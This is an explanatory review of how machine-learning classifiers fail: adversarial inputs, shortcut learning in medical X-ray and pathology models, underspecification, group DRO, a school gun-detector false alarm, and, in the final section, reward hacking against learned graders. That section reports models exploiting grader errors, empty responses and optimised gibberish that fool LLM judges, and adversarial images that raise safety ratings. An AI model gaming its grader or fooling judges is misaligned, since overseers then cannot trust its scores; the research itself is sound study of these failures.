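The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current assessment, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in 2025. The report describes altered inputs as a problem across many kinds of model and application. It says that stronger attacks later defeated many of the proposed defences, but that adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification have held up better. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that no change within a set limit alters the answer.

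According to the report, adversarial training and randomised smoothing lower accuracy on clean inputs, and formal verification takes so much computation that it is hard to use on large networks. NIST therefore doesn't recommend any of the three as a complete solution, and it advises organisations to weigh robustness against accuracy and other goals for each use. This is a fair reading of the laboratory evidence, but it applies less to the phishing pages, because all three defences protect against changes defined in advance, usually small ones, and a blurred or missing logo falls far outside a budget of 8/255.

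### Whether gradient attacks matter outside the laboratory

One view is that gradient attacks are mainly a laboratory concern, and field evidence supports much of it. Phishers got past detectors with image-editing tricks, Skylight Cyber did so with material from a harmless program, and the sticker attacks that worked well on researchers' own networks mostly failed on cars. A phishing page also only has to fool the detector and a hurried customer, not a security expert, so a criminal can change it far more than the limits usually assumed in research allow. On this view, a company would do better to spend its money on collecting recent phishing pages than on robustness to tiny changes.

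The reply that simple manual changes exploit the same errors as gradient attacks is convincing for the malware case. Cylance's product relied on a pattern that predicted "harmless" in its training data and that an attacker could easily add. Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack found the same kind of weakness in PDF detectors, so a gradient search by Cylance's own engineers might have found the flaw before anyone else did. The reply is weaker for the logos. A classifier could resist every change of 8/255 and still miss a half-covered logo, so the two failures can have different causes and need different repairs.

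It's also hard to know how common gradient attacks are. Security companies publish few details about the attacks they see, and their analysts may never see others, because an image with a well-made adversarial change looks normal. The absence of reported cases is therefore some evidence that criminals don't use these attacks, but not strong evidence.

The best argument that criminals don't use gradient attacks is the effort required, and that effort is falling. In 2004 an attacker who wanted a gradient had to build a model of the target. Today many products may share a vision encoder that anyone can download, and Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds on one graphics processor to attack an image through such an encoder. Attackers will probably still prefer simple tricks wherever they work. If developers block those tricks, the next easiest method may well be a gradient search on a public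 model.

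## How classifiers fail without an attacker

Classifiers also make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. A new scanner or an unusual background can stop a pattern from predicting its label, just as Skylight Cyber's doctored files did.

### How a shortcut forms and stays hidden

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by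 position instead of shape.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same regularities can't show which rule a network has learned. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can therefore do well on the test set, whereas one that overfits in the ordinary way has memorised accidents of its training examples and does badly there. The bias towards simple patterns and textures affects which rule a network learns, and so does the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network could not have used position in this way.

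Suppose 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that looks only at the ground scores 95% on a test set from that collection. On new photos where each animal appears equally often on both surfaces, it scores 50%. A larger test set from the original collection would only measure the 95% more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues describe real networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also argue that making a dataset much larger doesn't remove its shortcuts, because many of them reflect real regularities, such as where cows usually graze.

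### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap comes from the labeling, since Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

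The researchers trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together and tested it on images of other patients. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
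| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scores much higher on the combined test set than on either hospital's images alone. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore puts most pairs in the right order, even though it uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this rule has an AUC of 0.861. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because differences between the hospitals had inflated the first number.

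To test this explanation, the researchers built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The size of the harm to its performance in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the two Indiana confidence intervals overlap.

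A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cutting out the token would not have prevented this, because the rest of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

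Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

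### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Many of these groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the 112,120 NIH X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

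The researchers expected a dataset from a single region to be safer. They trained new networks on the Spanish images, which came from collections of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. These networks also performed well on held-back images and poorly on images from elsewhere. Using simpler networks didn't close the gap. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't close the gap either, so a difference in what the labels meant was not a good explanation.

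To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues computed which parts of an image most affected the output. These included the lungs, but also the image edges and the left-or-right markers. They then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the network was using something with no medical meaning, though one pair of images can't show how often a marker determines the prediction.

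Testing at another hospital, the usual remedy, can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both, for instance, a network can use a patient's sex to help predict it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that was lost at new hospitals, but not how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts.

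Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A detector for sharpness and contrast does not test for differences in markers or patient position.

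### Chest drains and untreated patients

Some shortcuts hold at almost every hospital and still make a classifier unsafe. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube called a chest drain that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

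In one test of a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), about 80% of the cases already had a chest drain, which treats the condition. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure might buy the classifier to find untreated patients, the group on which it performs worst.

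The cases without drains might also have been harder to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used the drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence that classifiers use them. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, who also differ in how often they have chest drains. When the researchers balanced the images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of that difference.

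Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a category contains distinct groups that nobody has labelled. It can occur even when the classifier hasn't learned a shortcut. A hip fracture network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. Subtle fractures are harder to see, and there were too few of them to have much effect on the overall figure.

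### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

The networks in these studies are small by current standards. In pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network trained on many slide images, and train a small classifier on the list of features it produces for each image. Larger and more varied training data might have reduced the influence of the hospital.

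De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected the medical centre, which was easier to predict from them than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews this work, the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model. De Jong and colleagues also computed a robustness index, which compares the influence of biology with that of the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that biology had slightly more influence than the centre.

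Features that reveal the hospital seem to have contributed to the classifiers' errors, although a classifier trained on them could have ignored that information. When the classifiers named the wrong cancer, they tended to confuse the slide with slides of another cancer from the same hospital, as one would expect if a shared staining procedure made the slides look alike.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. The models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), so more data probably helps somewhat. The group also tried adjusting the colours of the slides and removing differences between centres from the features, but even both corrections together didn't eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another.

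### Equal scores, different behaviour

In all these cases, something in the data led the classifier to learn the wrong pattern. A classifier can also behave badly in new conditions because the data didn't determine what it should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same test score. Which model it produces then depends on minor choices, such as the random starting weights.

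Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early data reveal only this difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for the peak, the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once, and the second less than 5%. A forecaster can't choose between them by fitting the early data more carefully, and needs outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

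A test on real data gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of British volunteers. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, which makes them almost interchangeable, and each predictor used a different selection of them. The predictors did about equally well on other British volunteers, but their performance varied much more in a group the study labeled "non-British". The rank correlation between the predictors' scores in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing a predictor for the second group by its British test score was little better than choosing one at random.

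The researchers then trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All had an accuracy close to 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points. The researchers tested these and other networks, including ones for medical images, language and health records, under changed conditions. In every application, they found that some behaviour that matters in practice depended on arbitrary choices in training.

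A shortcut is a rule that a particular classifier has learned, while underspecification is a property of the training procedure. The two can occur together, as with the pictures of stars and moons. Training on them doesn't determine whether a network uses shape or position, and a network that uses position has learned a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues report that networks differing only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts.

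Some shortcuts improve predictions on the test data, so every well-trained network will tend to use them, regardless of chance. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole they suspect is cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that relied on this ink. The ink improves predictions on such data because the doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that stops using it gets a lower test score. When the training procedure is merely underspecified, by contrast, an equally accurate model without the fault may exist, and developers could select it instead.

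Developers can tell the two situations apart by training the same network several times with different seeds and testing each copy under changed conditions. If all the copies fail in the same way, the wrong pattern probably fits the training data better than the right one. If only some fail, the data don't determine which pattern the network learns, and the developers need a test that reflects what they want from the classifier.

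### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts under controlled conditions. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

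After standard training, a ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of test images correctly. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%. The average hardly reflects this because waterbirds on land made up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In a test set with the same mix, getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only about 1.2 points.

The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had evidently memorised those 56 images without learning to recognise the bird on an unfamiliar background. A developer who checked training accuracy separately for each group would have seen nothing wrong.

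### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The method gives each group a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. In a slightly simplified form, each step updates them according to the groups' current losses $\ell_g$,

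$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q \ell_h}},$$

and then takes an ordinary gradient step in which each group's examples count in proportion to $q_g$. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, and if the losses stayed the same, after 20 updates the weights would be about 0.12 and 0.88. Training would then concentrate on the group that is doing badly until its loss came down.

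Group DRO barely works on a network that can memorise its training set. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, every group's loss is close to zero, so there is no worst group left to favour. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair, group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as standard training.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorisation harder, either by stopping training early or by greatly increasing the penalty on large weights. For Waterbirds, they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0, and worst-group accuracy under group DRO reached 84.6%. With standard training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the rare group first. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which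 gives small groups more weight in training, raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO to 90.5%.

The next table gives the results after the researchers tuned each method for its worst group. "Reweighting" means drawing training examples from every group equally often. In MultiNLI, a language task, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradicts".

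| Dataset | Accuracy | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, which more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Those averages apply only if waterbirds on land are as rare as they were in training. If the mix of groups changes, the standard network's accuracy could fall as low as 63.7%, while the group DRO network's would stay at 91.4% or above, as long as the images within each group remain similar. Reweighting is easier and gave most of the same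 benefit on the two image datasets, but it made results worse on MultiNLI.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, explain why making a classifier more robust often makes it less accurate on familiar data. A classifier is most accurate on that data when it uses every pattern that predicts the label, but to be robust it must ignore patterns that may not hold elsewhere. The researchers propose using causal knowledge to decide which patterns to keep, though they acknowledge that this knowledge generally can't come from the training data alone.

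Group DRO has the same limitation, because someone has to define the groups and label every training image with its group. This was easy for Waterbirds, where the researchers had chosen the backgrounds. For the X-rays, nobody had recorded the chest drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern in the errors. Sagawa and colleagues report that imperfectly specified groups can still help, but the method doesn't protect groups that nobody has thought of.

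Software can help find such groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's own internal features. Only 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. The same method found nothing useful in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this approach has a built-in weakness, because training encourages networks to discard differences in how an image was taken, and those differences may cause the errors. It adds that comparing results by age, sex or other recorded categories can't reveal a problem that nobody recorded.

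### A snack packet mistaken for a gun

On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert system that scans security camera video for visible firearms flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Police handcuffed him and three other students at gunpoint outside the school.

The students sued in November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes the events alleged in their complaint. The system raised the alert shortly before 7.04 pm, with 90% confidence. A reviewer at Omnilert looked at an image and approved the alert, which went to school officials and police. Three officials recognised the snack packet and cancelled the alert within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot from the original alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded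 it, and police set out at 7.21 pm. No court has ruled on these claims. School officials had earlier said that the principal didn't know about the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports instead that the school's safety department cancelled the alert only after the search.

If the complaint is right, the classifier made one error, a person at Omnilert repeated it, and other people corrected it in time. The armed response happened because someone failed to pass on or heed the correction. A more accurate classifier would have prevented the incident, but so would a rule that nobody acts on a cancelled alert. Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed", which may fairly describe the alert and the review but doesn't make the classification correct.

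It is still unclear why the classifier made the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) quotes the student as saying he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". EssentiallySports' *Did an AI Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore County High School* (2026) reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system had reacted to a hand gesture and found no evidence of racial bias. Even if the gesture triggered the alert, that doesn't explain what the classifier had learned. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as a way of holding objects that was common in its training pictures of guns. The image may also have been ambiguous, since a human reviewer approved it too. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need the original image, the training data and the chance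 to rerun the classifier with the bag or the hand altered.

The Inspector General also found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. Staff therefore have to check and dismiss almost every alert, so how they do this matters as much as the classifier. The figure alone doesn't show that the classifier is poor, because guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts.

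The same company's system also missed a real gun in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and himself in a cafeteria. The system was running, but Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gun was never in view of a camera using gun detection. The failure was in camera coverage, not classification. Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable detection on every eligible camera where feasible.

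## How models trained against a learned grader exploit its errors

A classifier can also fail because developers train another model to score well on it. People can't rate every answer a chatbot writes during training, so companies train a grader to predict their ratings and then train the chatbot to raise the grader's score. This training also makes bad answers more common if the grader overrates them.

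When a model exploits a learned grader's errors, researchers call it reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the term also covers cheating on visible test cases and tampering with the program that runs a test, neither of which requires a learned grader.

### From comparisons to a score

Graders usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one. The grader, often called a reward model, is typically a language model modified to output a single number $\hat r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$, and training fits

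$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b))}}.$$

A 2-point lead means an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The grader is in effect a classifier of answer pairs, and developers measure its accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

There are two main ways to use the score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods move the answers away from those the starting model $\pi_0$ would have given. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers, $\pi$, has moved:

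$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers to find out when a rising grader score stops meaning better answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a grader with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" grader compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored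 the resulting answers with the gold grader.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over the starting model followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the grader's errors reduce that gain later. Both depend on the grader, and their values differ between the two formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

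The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the experiment. They are calculated from the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, with the learned score set equal to $d$ for simplicity.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
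| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ and falls after that. Picking the best of 22,000 answers is about as good as picking the best of 6, but a developer who saw only the learned score would think it was three times as good.

In the experiment, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. Proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so a given KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

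The gold grader is a model too, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the ratings people give and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate grader. Longer answers are a well-known shortcut, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

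### Why the true score falls

Part of the gap between the two scores is ordinary selection. Suppose the learned score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high learned score also selects for lucky noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in the learned score is a gain in the true score. But the true score would then keep rising, just more slowly than the learned one, so this can't explain why the true score declines.

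Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the grader was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the grader may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Shortcuts fail in the same way under other distribution shifts, but here training itself causes the shift, by moving the model towards answers that score highly because of the shortcut.

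### Graders that reward empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on questions with known answers, using a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. The training collapsed as responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge marked these responses correct even though they contained only phrases that usually introduce a solution.

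The researchers then gave ten such empty responses, including bare punctuation, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. "Highest" is the highest acceptance rate for any combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
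| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a standard test for such judges, so its accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal the weakness. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted far fewer empty responses, so the larger judge wasn't safer. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a vote over five attempts lowered the large model's average false-acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the small model's to 40.4%. All these models have newer successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

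Graders that check each step of a solution have similar weaknesses. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only the scores from such graders. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The problems were hard for a model of that size, so the low accuracy shows a failure to improve rather than a loss of ability. The researchers attributed about 43% of the gain in score to style. One grader rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning, and another rewarded solutions so short that they contained almost nothing to mark wrong.

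*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports another unplanned case. The researchers were training a grader to write critiques and rewarded it when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, the grader repeated the same critique over and over, which raised this reward while its performance on the judging task fell.

Other researchers have searched for such errors on purpose. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public comparison of graders. The grader gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.48. Two versions of an automated search found meaningless text that averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively. Random gibberish averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5's answer.

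Graders that look at images can be exploited too. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) altered 750 unsafe images within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Under one set of instructions, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average safety rating for the images from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100, while random noise raised it only to 33.1. The effect varied with the judge and its instructions, and in one case the rating rose by only about 1 point. These attacks used the judge's own weights. In a separate test of image quality, images altered for Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised GPT-5's scores by less than 1 point. That change is too small to matter much in practice, though the paper calls it robust transfer.

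### How far the comparison with adversarial examples holds

The gibberish results closely match what Szegedy and colleagues found with images. A grader can do well on ordinary inputs and reject random ones, yet give very high scores to inputs that an optimiser finds.

An adversarial example starts from a particular input with a known label and stays within a set distance of it, whereas a model in training can replace the whole answer. This difference explains why, in work by Tiwari and colleagues, a model trained against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B exploited the grader even though a gradient search had failed to. The search looked for text that would raise the score of a faulty solution when added to it. On one small grader, the added text raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. That grader's overall score is its lowest score for any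 step, so adding text can't make up for a bad step. The trained model instead left out the steps that could be marked wrong. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

The comparison with an attacker also leaves out noise. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the selected score even if the grader's errors are purely random, whereas an attacker needs a weakness to exploit.

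Developers are also in a better position than the owner of a spam filter, because they control both models and can stop training, read the answers and replace the grader. That advantage may shrink as models improve. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for a model that could deliberately manipulate its grader, which they thought their own models could not do. In coding tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what their evaluator would accept. Such a model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need, though this doesn't show intent.

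### Limiting drift from the starting model

The most common repair subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

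The penalty works well against gibberish, because the starting model almost never writes it. It is less effective against a bad answer that the starting model already gave once in 100 times, since the penalty for giving that answer every time is only 4.6. It also discourages real improvements that require unusual answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

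How far a model can safely move depends on how much the grader has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

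where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The permitted drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, a grader that reported the expected true score given its data would bring no further gain but also no harm. The decline in real experiments comes from graders that are confidently wrong.

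To test the limit, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter grader in place of people and trained smaller graders on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity grows by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest grader, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either curve each further gain requires many times more data.

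### Using several graders

Developers can also train several graders and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If three graders give an answer 8, 7 and 2, it counts as a 2. This catches errors that depend on the random seed, but not a shortcut that all the graders learned from the same comparisons. Earlier work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that using several graders reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. Running them also takes more compute, and a good but unusual answer gets a low score if just one grader underrates it.

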